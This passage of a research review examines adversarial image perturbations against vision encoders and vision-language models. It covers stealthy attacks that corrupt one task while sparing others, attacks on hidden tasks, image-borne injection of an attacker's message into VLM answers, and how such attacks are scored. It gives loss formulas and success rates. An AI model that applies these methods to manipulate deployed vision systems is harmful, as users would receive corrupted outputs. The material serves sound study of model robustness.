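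An attack can spoil classification but leave segmentation largely intact when the two tasks use different encoders, whereas both tasks failed together on DINOv2. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DarkLLM*, trained a language model to convert written instructions into perturbations. They compared it with X-Transfer, which uses a collection of CLIP encoders to compute a single perturbation for all images. X-Transfer succeeded on 49% to 84% of images across four classification datasets with CLIP, but on only 2% to 5% with SAM2, a later version of the Segment Anything Model with its own encoder. A DarkLLM perturbation trained against both families, with a budget of 12/255, succeeded on 33% to 69% of images with CLIP and 19% to 31% with SAM2.

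SAM2 is hard to attack with these methods, which weakens the contrast. Even DarkSAM, a perturbation designed to make SAM find nothing, succeeded on only 1% to 7% of images with SAM2 in the same test. Its low success against CLIP (1% to 5%) is therefore weak evidence about whether segmentation attacks leave classification unaffected.

The same paper includes a cleaner comparison, between two patterns made with an older method, GD-UAP. One was made from a classifier and the other from a segmentation model, both based on a ResNet-152. Sun and colleagues tested the patterns on four CLIP encoders, where the average success rate against classification was 49% for the classifier's pattern and 41% for the segmentation model's. Against LLaVA's captions for COCO images, the rates were 10% and 8%. The original task made only a modest difference when the patterns were used on an unfamiliar encoder.

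### Which tasks suffer most

Hu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *XSPA*, restricted the perturbation to two thin diagonal lines that form an X and cover about 1.76% of the pixels. They used a CLIP model to compute the perturbation for 300 COCO photographs, and used GPT-4 to judge the captions and answers of six VLMs. The table shows the share of its clean score each VLM lost.

| VLM | Loss in captioning | Loss in question answering |
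|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 39% | 24% |
| OpenFlamingo | 83% | 68% |
| BLIP-2 with the ViT-L encoder | 71% | 70% |
| BLIP-2, standard version | 21% | 63% |
| InstructBLIP | 47% | 36% |

Captioning and question answering both got worse on every model, but not equally. Captioning declined clearly more on four of the six models, while the standard BLIP-2 kept most of its caption score and lost almost two thirds of its question-answering score. A caption that still looks right is therefore poor evidence that the model will answer questions correctly.

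Classification accuracy also fell, from 97% to 30% on the most affected CLIP encoder and from 98% to about 61% on the least affected. The attack damaged so many tasks partly because Hu and colleagues designed its loss to pull the image's embedding towards wrong captions and wrong answers as well as away from the correct class. They call the perturbation imperceptible, although GPT-4o's rating of how natural the images looked fell from 3.65 to between 2.7 and 2.9 on a four-point scale.

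Silva and colleagues attacked two parts of the encoder separately to look for a pattern in the tasks that failed. One attack changed the final embedding and the other the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The embedding attack fooled a classifier more often (97.9% of images against 86.4%, on one encoder with a budget of 2/255). The attention attack did more harm to captions, segmentation and depth estimates, which the researchers attribute to these tasks' dependence on spatial relations.

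The pattern is plausible, but it is little help to anyone who wants to preserve a task. With a budget of 8/255, mean IoU for segmentation on the small DINOv2 encoder fell from 42% to 0.8% under the attention attack and to 2.6% under the embedding attack, both too low to be useful. Depth estimates degraded less. The typical error rose from 0.49 to about 1.5 under either attack, compared with 2.60 under an attack designed for depth.

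### How much damage an ordinary attack does

Most of the attacks above were meant to spread across tasks, so their results show how badly several tasks can fail together, not how much a typical single-task attack harms other tasks by accident. There is much less evidence on accidental harm, and it consists of Pulfer and colleagues' classification and segmentation attacks, the three single-task attacks on LLaVA, and the two retrieval methods tested on BLIP-2's captions. In these tests, untargeted tasks lost 23% to 83% of their clean score. Averaging those losses would make little sense because CIDEr, accuracy and mean IoU fall at different rates, and the tests cover only a few encoders.

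An ordinary attack could do less damage than these did. All of these attacks are designed to make the output as wrong as possible, and projected gradient descent keeps increasing the loss after the answer has changed. Pulfer and colleagues' classification attack left no image correctly classified, so a weaker perturbation might have changed nearly as many labels and done less harm to segmentation. Their main comparison of the two tasks doesn't test this, because it uses only one strength, 40 decibels. The attacks on DINOv2 and LLaVA also used the same encoder to compute the perturbation and to test the other tasks, which should make the damage greatest.

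The intended change also matters, since hiding one pedestrian doesn't require ruining the whole output. But none of these experiments measures how such an attack affects the other tasks when its loss has no term to protect them.

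## Can a perturbation change one task and spare the rest?

A perturbation can ruin one task and leave others close to their scores on clean images, at least on the network used to compute it, if its loss includes terms that protect them. Most of the evidence is average scores against human labels, which can hide changes in individual outputs.

### Two precursors from 2017

Metzen and colleagues met this problem inside a single task when they hid pedestrians from a segmentation network. Their loss treats the two regions separately:

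loss = (1/N) · [ ω · Σ(pedestrian pixels) + (1 − ω) · Σ(other pixels) ]

Here ω is the weight on hiding pedestrians, N is the number of pixels, and each sum adds up how far the network's output is from the label the attacker wants. These labels come from the network's own prediction on the clean image, since a real attacker wouldn't have human labels. The loss is therefore lower when the output agrees with these labels, and the researchers' percentage of preserved pixels also measures agreement.

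Changing some labels conflicts with preserving others because a segmentation network uses a large area of the image to label each pixel, and these areas overlap. A change that hides a pedestrian may also relabel the pavement beside it. Standard losses make this worse because they keep falling as the network becomes more confident in labels that already match the intended ones. Metzen and colleagues set a pixel's loss to zero once the network's confidence in the intended label passes 0.75. The optimisation can then focus on pixels that are still wrong, but the confidence of a preserved label can drop from 0.99 to 0.76 without increasing the loss.

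Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues (2017), in *Semi-Adversarial Networks*, tried to spare a separate task. They wanted face photographs that a face matcher, a program that scores how alike two faces are, could still use but a gender classifier could not. They trained a network to produce such photographs, with an objective of three parts to minimise:

J = λ₁ · difference + λ₂ · gender + λ₃ · matching

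The difference term grows as the perturbed photograph becomes less like the original. The gender term grows when the classifier identifies the gender correctly. The matcher describes each face with a list of 2,622 numbers, and the matching term is the squared distance between the lists for the original and perturbed faces.

The training departed from this formula. The difference term was used only in a first stage, in which the network learned to reproduce faces, and the second stage used the other two terms with equal, untuned weights. The network produces several versions of each face by combining it with an average male or female face. The second stage rewarded wrong gender predictions on the version made with the opposite gender's average, but it computed the matching term only on the version made with the average for the person's own gender. So no term in the loss directly preserved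 face matching on the images meant to hide gender.

Mirjalili and colleagues report that face recognition still worked on their perturbed photographs but gender classification did not. They tested recognition by matching perturbed photographs against unperturbed ones of the same person, using commercial software that had not been used in training. Three of their four test collections were also new to the network. Because the matching software was not involved in training, this is a stronger kind of test than most later work offers.

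### A limit on every other task's loss

For a network with one shared encoder and a separate head for each task, Guo and colleagues turn their rule that no other task's loss may rise above its clean value into a constrained problem:

maximise L_target(x+δ, y_target)

subject to L_i(x+δ, y_i) ≤ L_i(x, y_i) for every other task i, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L_i is the loss on task i and y_i is the true label. An unchanged image always satisfies the constraint, so the open question is how much damage the constraint permits.

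Because the constraints are hard to handle directly, Guo and colleagues replace them with a weighted sum:

maximise Σ w_i · L_i(x+δ, y_i)

The target task has a positive weight and every other task a negative one, so the optimisation raises the target's loss and lowers the others. If the negative weights are too small, the other tasks still suffer. If they are too large, those tasks improve but the attack on the target weakens. An attacker can search for suitable weights by hand, which takes many trials, or adjust them after every step of the attack:

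w_i ← w_i − λ_i · [ L_i(x+δ, y_i) − L_i(x, y_i) ]

A spared task's weight becomes more negative, protecting the task more, when the task's loss is above its clean value, and moves back towards zero when the loss is below it. The step size λ_i shrinks each time the constraint holds, which helps the weight settle.

For example, suppose an image has two pixel values. Raising the first by one step adds 3 to the target task's loss and 1 to the other task's loss, while raising the second by one step adds 1 to the target's loss and 2 to the other's. The budget is one step, the target's weight is 1, the other task's weight starts at −0.3, and λ is 0.1.

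| Step | Weight on the other task | Change to the two pixel values | Change in target loss | Change in other loss | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | +1, +1 | +4 | +3 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −0.6 | +1, 0 | +3 | +1 | −0.7 |
| 3 | −0.7 | +1, −1 | +2 | −1 | −0.6 |

The attack loses half of its effect on the target in order to lower the other loss, and it lowers that loss further than needed to spare the other task. Changes of +1 and −0.5 would have raised the target loss by 2.5 and left the other loss unchanged. A real photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and there are only a few tasks to protect, so there are far more ways to harm one task without harming another.

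### Results on indoor and street photographs

Guo and colleagues tested the method on three NYUv2 tasks: segmentation, depth and surface angle. Their non-stealthy attack raises the target task's loss, whatever the effect on the other tasks. They scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so their budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 equal one and four steps on the usual 0–255 scale.

The figures below are for projected gradient descent aimed at segmentation, with weights chosen by hand. Segmentation scores are mean IoU with human labels. Lower is better for both errors. The last three columns are for a network trained on perturbed images so that it learns to resist them (adversarial training).

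| Attack on segmentation | Segmentation | Depth error | Surface angle error | Segmentation, adversarially trained | Depth error, adversarially trained | Surface angle error, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.6 | 23.4° | see below | see below | see below |
| Non-stealthy, 2/255 | 26.2% | 51.8 | 26.7° | 33.2% | 52.3 | 28.0° |
| Stealthy, 2/255 | 26.5% | 37.9 | 23.0° | 35.7% | 36.8 | 23.0° |
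| Non-stealthy, 8/255 | 10.1% | 78.4 | 36.2° | 23.3% | 61.4 | 31.0° |
| Stealthy, 8/255 | 13.0% | 37.9 | 22.6° | 27.5% | 39.9 | 22.9° |

On the undefended network, the larger non-stealthy attack nearly doubled the depth error. The stealthy attack kept the depth error slightly below its clean value and still destroyed most of the segmentation, though it did about three points less damage there than the non-stealthy attack. Attacks on depth had similar results. At 8/255, the attack without protection for the other tasks raised the depth error to 240.5 and left segmentation at 14.6%. With protection, the depth error rose to 229.6 and segmentation scored 47.1%. The automatic weights worked about as well as the hand-chosen ones.

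On the street photographs in Cityscapes, the three tasks were segmentation, part segmentation (labelling the parts of objects) and disparity (the shift between two camera views, which software can use to calculate distance).

| Attack on segmentation | Segmentation | Part segmentation | Disparity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 51.8% | 81.5 |
| Non-stealthy, 2/255 | 28.0% | 43.8% | 98.7 |
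| Stealthy, 2/255 | 25.3% | 52.5% | 79.7 |
| Non-stealthy, 8/255 | 11.3% | 19.2% | 164.2 |
| Stealthy, 8/255 | 10.6% | 51.8% | 78.7 |

Here the stealthy attack did more damage to its target than the non-stealthy one. The gap was larger for attacks on disparity, where at the smaller budget the attack raised the error to 278 without protecting the other tasks and to 367 while protecting them. Guo and colleagues count this in favour of their method, but adding constraints to a maximisation problem cannot raise the true maximum. Either the non-stealthy attack stopped well short of the damage it could have done, or a higher loss did not translate into a worse score. In both cases, the comparison may understate how much damage an attacker gives up by sparing the other tasks.

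Adversarial training made the target task, segmentation, harder to degrade. On Cityscapes at 2/255, segmentation scored 42.3% after the stealthy attack and 33.2% after the non-stealthy one. At 8/255, with a closely related attack, the iterative fast gradient sign method, it scored 34.3% after the stealthy version and 30.3% after the non-stealthy one. The stealthy attack still kept the other two tasks at about the clean scores in the tables.

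However, the paper reports the same clean scores, to two decimal places, for the adversarially trained networks as for the undefended ones. Retraining a network on perturbed images would almost certainly change its clean scores, so readers can't reliably tell whether the spared tasks matched the retrained network's own clean performance. One supplementary result also looks like a mistake, because an attack on depth at 8/255 left the depth error at 39.6, below the clean value, while the same attack at half that budget raised it to 60.6.

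### What the constraint leaves open

The constraint limits a loss, but people who use the output care about labels and distances. Suppose a network choosing between two classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 at each of two pixels. The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which averages 0.51 over the two pixels. If a perturbation changes the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.45, the average loss falls to 0.40, so the constraint holds, but the network now mislabels the second pixel.

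Outputs can also change without any change in loss. If a car is 20 metres away, depth estimates of 21 metres and 19 metres have the same absolute error, so a perturbation could move the estimate from one to the other without changing a loss based on that error.

One remedy is to compute the loss on the spared tasks against the network's predictions on the clean image instead of the true labels, as Metzen and colleagues do. The attacker would then not need labels, which are hard to get for a photograph of an unfamiliar street. But the clean depth estimate has no error when compared with itself, so the constraint would rule out any change to it. The attacker would have to choose a tolerance, such as half a metre, and could then report how often the depth estimate for the perturbed image stayed within it.

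All the protected tasks also run on one network whose parameters the attacker knows, so the constraint doesn't cover a separate depth estimator or a VLM.

### Attacking a task the attacker cannot query

An attacker may not know how the target task works or even that it exists. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a face recognition system at a building entrance that secretly estimates visitors' age and gender. In the paper's setting, the attacker has the shared encoder, perhaps because the developer used a public one, and at least the outputs of the visible tasks' heads. The attacker has neither the hidden task's head nor any labels for it.

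Their attack makes use of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an ability when further training doesn't exercise it. The attacker first trains a copy of the encoder on the visible tasks alone, with their heads fixed. The copy should get worse at the hidden task and stay good at the others. The attacker then looks for a perturbation that makes the original encoder B produce the features that the forgetful copy B′ gives for the clean image:

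minimise ‖ B(x+δ) − B′(x) ‖

This worked only for tasks that the copy forgot easily. When "smiling" was the hidden task on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 49.2%. For "wearing lipstick" it fell only from 93.0% to 88.3%. A second version therefore pushes the features further in the direction in which forgetting moved them:

minimise ‖ B(x+δ) − [ B(x) + β · (B′(x) − B(x)) ] ‖ + γ · (loss on the visible tasks)

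The setting β controls how far the attack pushes, and γ controls how strongly it protects the visible tasks. Since the attacker can't observe the hidden task, Zhe and colleagues chose settings under which no visible task lost more than 10 points of accuracy.

They measure both goals by subtracting accuracy on the perturbed images from clean accuracy. The goals are a large difference on the hidden task and a small one on the visible tasks. However, their tables use the hidden task's clean accuracy as the clean figure for the visible tasks too. The table below instead uses the average clean accuracy over the visible tasks, assuming that the perturbed figures are also averages. The results are for β = 20, γ = 1, a pixel budget of 8 and the simplest kind of head, a single linear layer. The last three rows come from DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs.

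| Hidden task | Hidden task, clean | Hidden task, perturbed | Visible tasks, clean | Visible tasks, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.7% | 37.4% | 88.6% | 99.8% |
| Wavy hair | 81.2% | 23.7% | 92.7% | 99.8% |
| Wearing lipstick | 93.0% | 38.6% | 89.8% | 99.8% |
| Smiling | 92.1% | 30.6% | 90.0% | 99.8% |
| Black hair | 88.2% | 41.7% | 91.0% | 99.7% |
| Type of garment | 81.8% | 18.9% | 78.3% | 93.2% |
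| Sleeve length | 85.7% | 17.7% | 76.4% | 96.0% |
| Neckline | 70.9% | 29.3% | 83.8% | 97.3% |

These attacks are strong for someone without access to the target's head, and they still worked when the attacker could see only the outputs of the visible heads. But pushing accuracy far below 50% on a yes-or-no question doesn't hide the answer, because anyone who knew about the perturbation could reverse the predictions. For wavy hair, they would be right 76% of the time.

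The term that protects the visible tasks appears to matter a great deal on DeepFashion. With β = 10 and no such term, the attack on garment type left the visible tasks at only 36.2%. The run with the term also used a different β, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the term's effect.

Correcting the clean figures changes the conclusion for non-linear heads. In the row for wavy hair, average accuracy on the four visible tasks fell almost 10 points, from 92.7% on clean images to 83.0%. The row appears to show a slight improvement because it gives the clean figure as 81.4%, which is the accuracy for wavy hair itself. In the same test, the visible tasks on DeepFashion lost between 2 and 8 points, still much less than under an attack not designed to protect them.

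### Scores that beat the clean image

Many of the spared tasks did better on the perturbed images than on the clean ones. When Guo and colleagues attacked depth on NYUv2 at 8/255 with automatic weights, segmentation rose from 46.6% to 52.8%. This gain does not by itself show that the perturbation made the photographs more useful.

A simpler explanation is that the perturbation was fitted to the labels. A negative weight makes the optimisation lower the loss against the image's label, the reverse of the usual attack. If a classifier gives "wavy hair" a probability of 0.45 and the label says the hair is wavy, a small push can raise the probability to 0.6 and correct the answer without making the hair any easier to see. If the label is wrong, the same procedure will push the classifier towards the wrong answer.

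Zhe and colleagues offer another explanation for their own results, that the copy had learned from images the original was not trained on. The owner trained the original network on 90% of the data, and the attacker trained the copy further on the remaining 10%. The extra data may help a little, but the gains look too large for that. Average accuracy on the other two clothing tasks rose from 76.4% to 99.6% when the attack targeted sleeve length using the first version of the method, which has no label term in the perturbation's loss. The attacker used the same 10% of the data to train the copy and to generate the perturbed images, so the copy had probably memorised those images' labels, and the perturbation then passed them on to the original encoder through its features.

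Two controls could test whether the perturbation really makes a photograph clearer. One is to run the perturbed images through networks that played no part in the attack, since they should also do better on a clearer photograph. The other is to compute the perturbation with deliberately wrong labels for the spared tasks and check whether the network's answers follow those labels. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Zhe and colleagues report such a test.

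These gains count as changes when measured by agreement with the network's answers on the clean images. When sleeve length was hidden, average accuracy on the visible tasks rose from 76.4% to 96.0%, so at least 19.6% of the answers must have changed. An operator who compared the answers before and after the attack would see these changes, even though the tasks count as fully preserved when measured by the difference in accuracy.

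## How are attacks on vision-language models tested for what they leave intact?

The most direct test is to ask the VLM two questions about each perturbed image, one whose answer the attacker wants to change and one whose answer should stay the same. Few papers do this. Most report only the attack success rate, which measures the effect on the target answer but not on answers about the rest of the image.

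### Replacing the whole picture or changing one answer

Some attacks try to replace everything a VLM reports about an image. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three commercial VLMs described a perturbed photograph of a pizza as elephants in their natural environment.

Other attacks try to change a single detail. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls these attacks fine-grained and the kind described above global. One of the paper's fine-grained perturbations made GPT-4 call a person's coat blue. When asked where the person was, GPT-4 still answered that they were walking along a cobblestone street.

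The attack success rate doesn't measure whether a perturbation changes only the targeted content or other content as well. Suppose a photograph shows a cat watching a laptop, and the attacker wants the VLM to answer "a dog" when someone asks what the animal is. A perturbation that changes only how the VLM identifies the animal counts as a success, but so does one that makes the VLM interpret the whole photograph as a dog asleep on a bed, with no laptop.

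### How IPGA-R protects the rest of the image

Cao and colleagues attack the projector, which links a VLM's image encoder to its language model. They use the Q-Former, the projector in BLIP-2, which condenses an image into 32 lists of numbers called query outputs. Each tends to capture a different aspect of the picture. Their basic attack, IPGA (Intermediate Projector Guided Attack), moves the query outputs towards the text of the wrong answer. IPGA-R adds a penalty for disturbing the outputs that have little to do with that answer:

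loss = target loss + λ · Σ ‖ qᵢ(x+δ) − qᵢ(x) ‖²

Here qᵢ is the i-th query output and λ is 0.0001. At every step, the attack finds the three query outputs most similar to the target text and excludes them from the sum, which leaves them free to change. The sum covers the other 29. The penalty compares the model's features for the perturbed image with those for the clean image, so it needs no labels and can't produce the suspicious gains of attacks that push the spared tasks towards their labels.

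The test images come from GQA, a public collection of questions about photographs. For each image, Cao and colleagues chose a target question, had GPT-4o write a false answer to it, and added an unrelated question about a part of the image that did not overlap with the target. They kept only cases where all five open VLMs answered both questions correctly on the clean image, which left 1,065 triplets of image, target question and unrelated question. All attacks ran for 200 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The strongest baseline, Chain-of-Attack, captions the perturbed image at every step and uses the caption to guide the next step.

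| VLM | Chain-of-Attack, success | Chain-of-Attack, unrelated answers kept | IPGA, success | IPGA, unrelated answers kept | IPGA-R, success | IPGA-R, unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 81.7% | 60.9% | 83.0% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 85.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 76.8% | 70.1% | 83.2% | 80.5% | 85.8% | 86.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64.7% | 65.8% | 66.6% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| LLaVA | 61.2% | 64.6% | 66.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% | 76.7% |
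| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.6% | 74.0% | 53.9% | 82.3% | 52.4% | 83.4% |

On BLIP-2, Chain-of-Attack and IPGA-R have almost the same success rate, but they differ in how they affect unrelated answers. All 1,065 of these answers were right before the attack. Chain-of-Attack made 416 of them wrong, IPGA made 207 wrong, and IPGA-R, which adds a penalty term to protect unrelated content, made 158 wrong, or about 15%. Most of the improvement over Chain-of-Attack therefore comes from the basic IPGA attack rather than the penalty.

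The filter also makes accuracy on unrelated questions the same as agreement with the clean answers, because when clean accuracy is 100%, no answer can go from wrong to right.

Cao and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, but for each open VLM they computed the perturbation on the same image encoder that the VLM uses. LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT have no Q-Former, so the results show that the attack carries over to a different projector, but not that the unrelated answers would stay intact on a VLM with a different encoder.

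### How many images pass both tests

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed needs to change the target answer and preserve the unrelated answer on the same image. The joint success rate is the share of images on which both happen. Cao and colleagues report only a separate average for each outcome, so the joint rate is uncertain.

On BLIP-2, IPGA-R changed the target answer on 887 images and broke the unrelated answer on 158. If all 158 are among the 887, only 729 images pass both tests, or 68.5%. If as many as possible of the 158 are images on which the attack failed anyway, all 887 pass, or 83.3%. In general, with a success rate s and a share c of unrelated answers kept,

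s + c − 1 ≤ joint success rate ≤ the smaller of s and c

and the lower limit is zero if s + c is less than 1.

| VLM | Joint success, Chain-of-Attack | Joint success, IPGA-R |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 42.6–60.9% | 68.5–83.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 47.0–70.1% | 71.8–85.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.5–64.7% | 41.0–66.9% |
| LLaVA | 25.8–61.2% | 42.2–65.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 25.5–51.6% | 35.8–52.4% |

IPGA-R is certainly better on BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, where the ranges don't overlap. It is probably better on the other three models too, but the averages are not enough to prove it. They are also not enough to prove that the penalty raises joint success on BLIP-2, because the range for plain IPGA is 63.6% to 80.6%.

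If the two outcomes were independent, IPGA-R's joint success rate on BLIP-2 would be 0.833 × 0.852, or about 71%. The true rate may well be lower. Perturbations that affect an image more strongly are more likely to change both the targeted answer and the unrelated one, so the changes to unrelated answers are probably concentrated among the successful attacks.

Counting how many individual images meet every condition avoids guesswork. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) did this in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* for attacks on Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, although their aim was to replace the main object completely. They asked separate questions about each perturbed image and counted a full success only if the model's answers identified the new object, said it was present and said the old one was absent. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the model answered that the new object was present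 in 80.6% of 469 image pairs, but only 38.2% met all the conditions. At 2/255, the figures were 35.0% and 8.7%.

In many of the remaining cases, the model's answer mixed both pictures. Even some full successes kept part of the original scene. When the attack replaced a dog with a cat, the model's description placed the new picture's tabby on the old picture's sunlit stone steps. Zhang and colleagues call this semantic fusion. The steps are an unwanted leftover for an attacker who wants to swap the whole scene, but someone who wants to change only the animal would want them to survive. The same method would measure joint success if questions about the rest of the scene replaced the question about the old object.

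### What one unrelated question can establish

Asking one unrelated question about each of 1,065 images is enough to estimate the average fairly precisely. The 95% interval around IPGA-R's 85.2% on BLIP-2 is about two points either way. But this is an average over single questions, and users usually ask a VLM several questions about a photograph.

Suppose each image had ten unrelated questions and 85.2% of all the answers survived the attack. All ten answers would survive on only 20% of images if the failures were independent, but on 85% if the failures all fell on the same images. Testing one question per image can't distinguish these cases, so it can't establish how many images remain usable for a whole conversation.

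Guessing may also inflate the score, because some of the unrelated questions are yes-or-no questions. If they all were, a score of 85.2% would mean that the relevant content had survived on about 70% of images. Cao and colleagues don't break the results down by question type.

The filter introduces two opposing biases. Questions that five models all answer correctly are probably easy, and easy answers may be hard to disturb. But some of the correct answers on clean images were lucky, and any small change to the image could undo them. A control with random noise or ordinary compression would show how many answers break without an attack. The paper has no such control, but its tests of defences give some indication. One defence, DiffPure, uses an image generator to rebuild the photograph without the perturbation. The figures below are for IPGA-R.

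| VLM | Success, no defence | Unrelated answers kept, no defence | Success after JPEG | Unrelated answers kept after JPEG | Success after DiffPure | Unrelated answers kept after DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 83.3% | 85.2% | 22.2% | 65.1% | 6.9% | 91.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 85.8% | 86.0% | 21.0% | 93.5% | 6.1% | 91.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.9% | 74.2% | 17.9% | 68.6% | 10.4% | 75.5% |

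On MiniGPT-4, DiffPure removed most of the attack's effect on the target question, but a quarter of the unrelated answers were still wrong. The share of unrelated answers that stayed correct after DiffPure was also about 75% for Chain-of-Attack and a third attack, so much of the loss on MiniGPT-4 may come from the model's sensitivity to any change in the image. On BLIP-2, this share ranged from 61% to 85% across the three attacks without a defence, but was about 64% or 65% for all three after JPEG compression. This again suggests that the loss came more from the processing than from the perturbation. Running the clean photographs through the same defences would have shown whether this was true for both models.

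### Similarity to a target caption

Papers on global attacks often score the VLM's caption by its similarity to the caption the attacker wanted. A text encoder, usually from CLIP, turns each caption into an embedding, and the score is the cosine between the two embeddings. Unrelated captions can score well above zero. In Cao and colleagues' captioning test, BLIP-2's captions of clean images scored 0.476 against randomly drawn target captions, averaged over five CLIP text encoders. The attacks Chain-of-Attack and IPGA reached 0.785 and 0.827.

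A rough correction is to measure how much of the distance from this floor to 1 an attack covers:

corrected score = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

This gives 0.59 for Chain-of-Attack and 0.67 for IPGA. The floor has to come from the same VLM and text encoders. It was 0.405 for MiniGPT-4 and 0.491 for InstructBLIP, and *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports 0.422 for UniDiffuser, which can also caption images.

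Even a corrected similarity score doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. On LLaVA, a baseline called MF-it had a higher similarity score than one called SU (0.667 against 0.658), but GPT-4 judged fewer of MF-it's captions to match the target (37.6% against 40.2%). *SGHA-Attack* reports separately how often an attack fooled the model and how often it reached the target. One attack on UniDiffuser fooled the model on 72.3% of images but reached the target on only 18.0%, so on more than half of the images it made the caption wrong without producing the target one.

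Similarity to the target also doesn't measure whether the original content is still there. Zhang and colleagues point out that a caption that keeps the old object and adds the new one can score high. An evaluator could instead compare the captions of the clean and perturbed images, but this would overstate preservation, because two captions with nothing in common may still have a similarity of 0.48.

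### Disrupted answers and delivered content

Some papers count any changed answer as a success. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) separated changed answers from answers that contained the attacker's chosen message, such as a web address or an advertisement, in response to ordinary questions about an image. Liu and Lao computed perturbations for seven messages with three combinations of surrogate models, added them to seven images with a budget of 16/255, and put 15 questions about each image to up to four small open VLMs. This gave 6,615 pairs of responses, one to the clean image and one to the perturbed image.

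A program classed 66.4% of responses as disrupted, meaning that their wording had a similarity below 0.85 with the clean response. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated 46.6% of responses as substantially or completely changed. But only 50 responses (0.756%) contained anything related to the attacker's message, and only two contained the message or something very close to it.

One of those two came from a screenshot of Python code, which Qwen2.5-VL had transcribed correctly from the clean image. Given the perturbed image, the model described what looked like a web browser and produced the attacker's address. The attack delivered its message but did not leave the image usable for transcribing the code.

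The overall percentages don't show how much the models differed. BLIP-2 supplied a third of the pairs, and the program found no disruption in any of them. Liu and Lao suggest that its Q-Former filters out the perturbation. Their appendix gives a simpler explanation, that BLIP-2 merely repeated the question for both images, so its answers matched perfectly but were useless. Cao and colleagues changed 83% of the target answers of a different version of BLIP-2 with half the budget, so the Q-Former does not reliably protect against such attacks.

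Without BLIP-2, the program counts 99.5% of responses as disrupted and the judge counts about 70%. Only 1.1% of responses contain related content. A usability test should therefore first check that the model gives a real answer to the clean image. All 6,615 pairs also come from just seven images, so the study is narrower than the number of pairs makes it look.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, found a similar gap with 1,000 source images and four open VLMs, three of which were not in Liu and Lao's study. Attacks that only had to change the description succeeded on at least 93% of images, compared with 1.6% to 47% for attacks that had to produce a particular description. The perturbation budgets were large, from about 13/255 to 51/255. These results suggest that spoiling an answer is much easier than controlling it, so a success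 rate that counts any change may mostly measure lost usability.

### How far to trust the judge

Most of these figures depend on a language model that compares two answers, and small differences in its instructions can affect the results. Zini and colleagues instructed the model to call two descriptions close if they shared the same main "idea, object, or action", and different if they described a different one. "A man walking a dog" and "a woman walking a child" share an action but not an object, so the model could return "true" under both instructions for the same pair. The paper does not report comparing the model's judgments with people's.

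Liu and Lao checked DeepSeek's labels against those of a "human labeller", which was actually another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. The two models' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 for whether the attacker's content appeared. For how much the response had changed, kappa was 0.50, or 0.64 when near misses counted as smaller disagreements. DeepSeek chose a milder category than Claude on about 30% of pairs. The 46.6% figure is therefore fairly uncertain, and agreement between two language models doesn't rule out shared errors.

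Rare outcomes need a stricter check. If a judge wrongly reports the attacker's content in a share f of the responses without it, and misses a share m of the real cases, then

reported rate = true rate × (1 − m) + (1 − true rate) × f

With a false-alarm rate f of only 1%, a judge would flag more than 0.756% of responses even if none contained the content. Liu and Lao found no false alarms in their sample of 110 pairs and conclude that their rate is, if anything, too low. But finding none in about 100 negative cases is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The exact value of 0.756% is therefore uncertain, though the true rate is still far below 46.6% whether that value is too high or too low.

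A score can also combine outcomes that a usability test should separate. *V-Attack* (2025), which tries to change one object in each of 300 photographs, scores an answer 0 if it names the original object, 1 if it names the target, and 0.5 if it is ambiguous or unrelated. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the answers named the target and half named the original object, or that every answer was ambiguous or unrelated.

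Cao and colleagues score their question-answering test without a judge, counting an answer as correct only if it matches the expected one. This method is easy to reproduce but strict about wording, so it suits models that reply in a word or two better than it suits GPT-4, whose sample answers in the paper are whole sentences. The researchers do not explain how they matched those sentences to GQA's short labels.

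### Answers that fit together

*Replace-then-Perturb* (Jang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test of whether a model can still answer follow-up questions that relate the changed object to the rest of the scene. For example, if a perturbation replaces an apple with a baseball, the model should still give a sensible answer to "What is below the baseball?" based on the original scene.

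Their attack first makes an edited picture that shows what the VLM should see. A segmentation model finds the apple, and an image generator paints a baseball in its place. The attack then perturbs the original photograph until the image encoder's patch features resemble those of the edited picture. Because the edited picture contains the whole scene, the attack's target includes the unchanged parts as well as the new object. In one example, the attack replaced a man's phone with boxing gloves, and LLaVA-1.5 answered that he was concentrating on the gloves. After a simpler attack that only moved the image's embedding towards the words for the new object, the model answered that he was still focused on the phone.

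The test set has 100 images and 1,001 questions. The answers to 499 questions should change with the object, and the answers to the other 502 should stay the same. This is a good design because it includes both kinds of answer and about ten questions per image.

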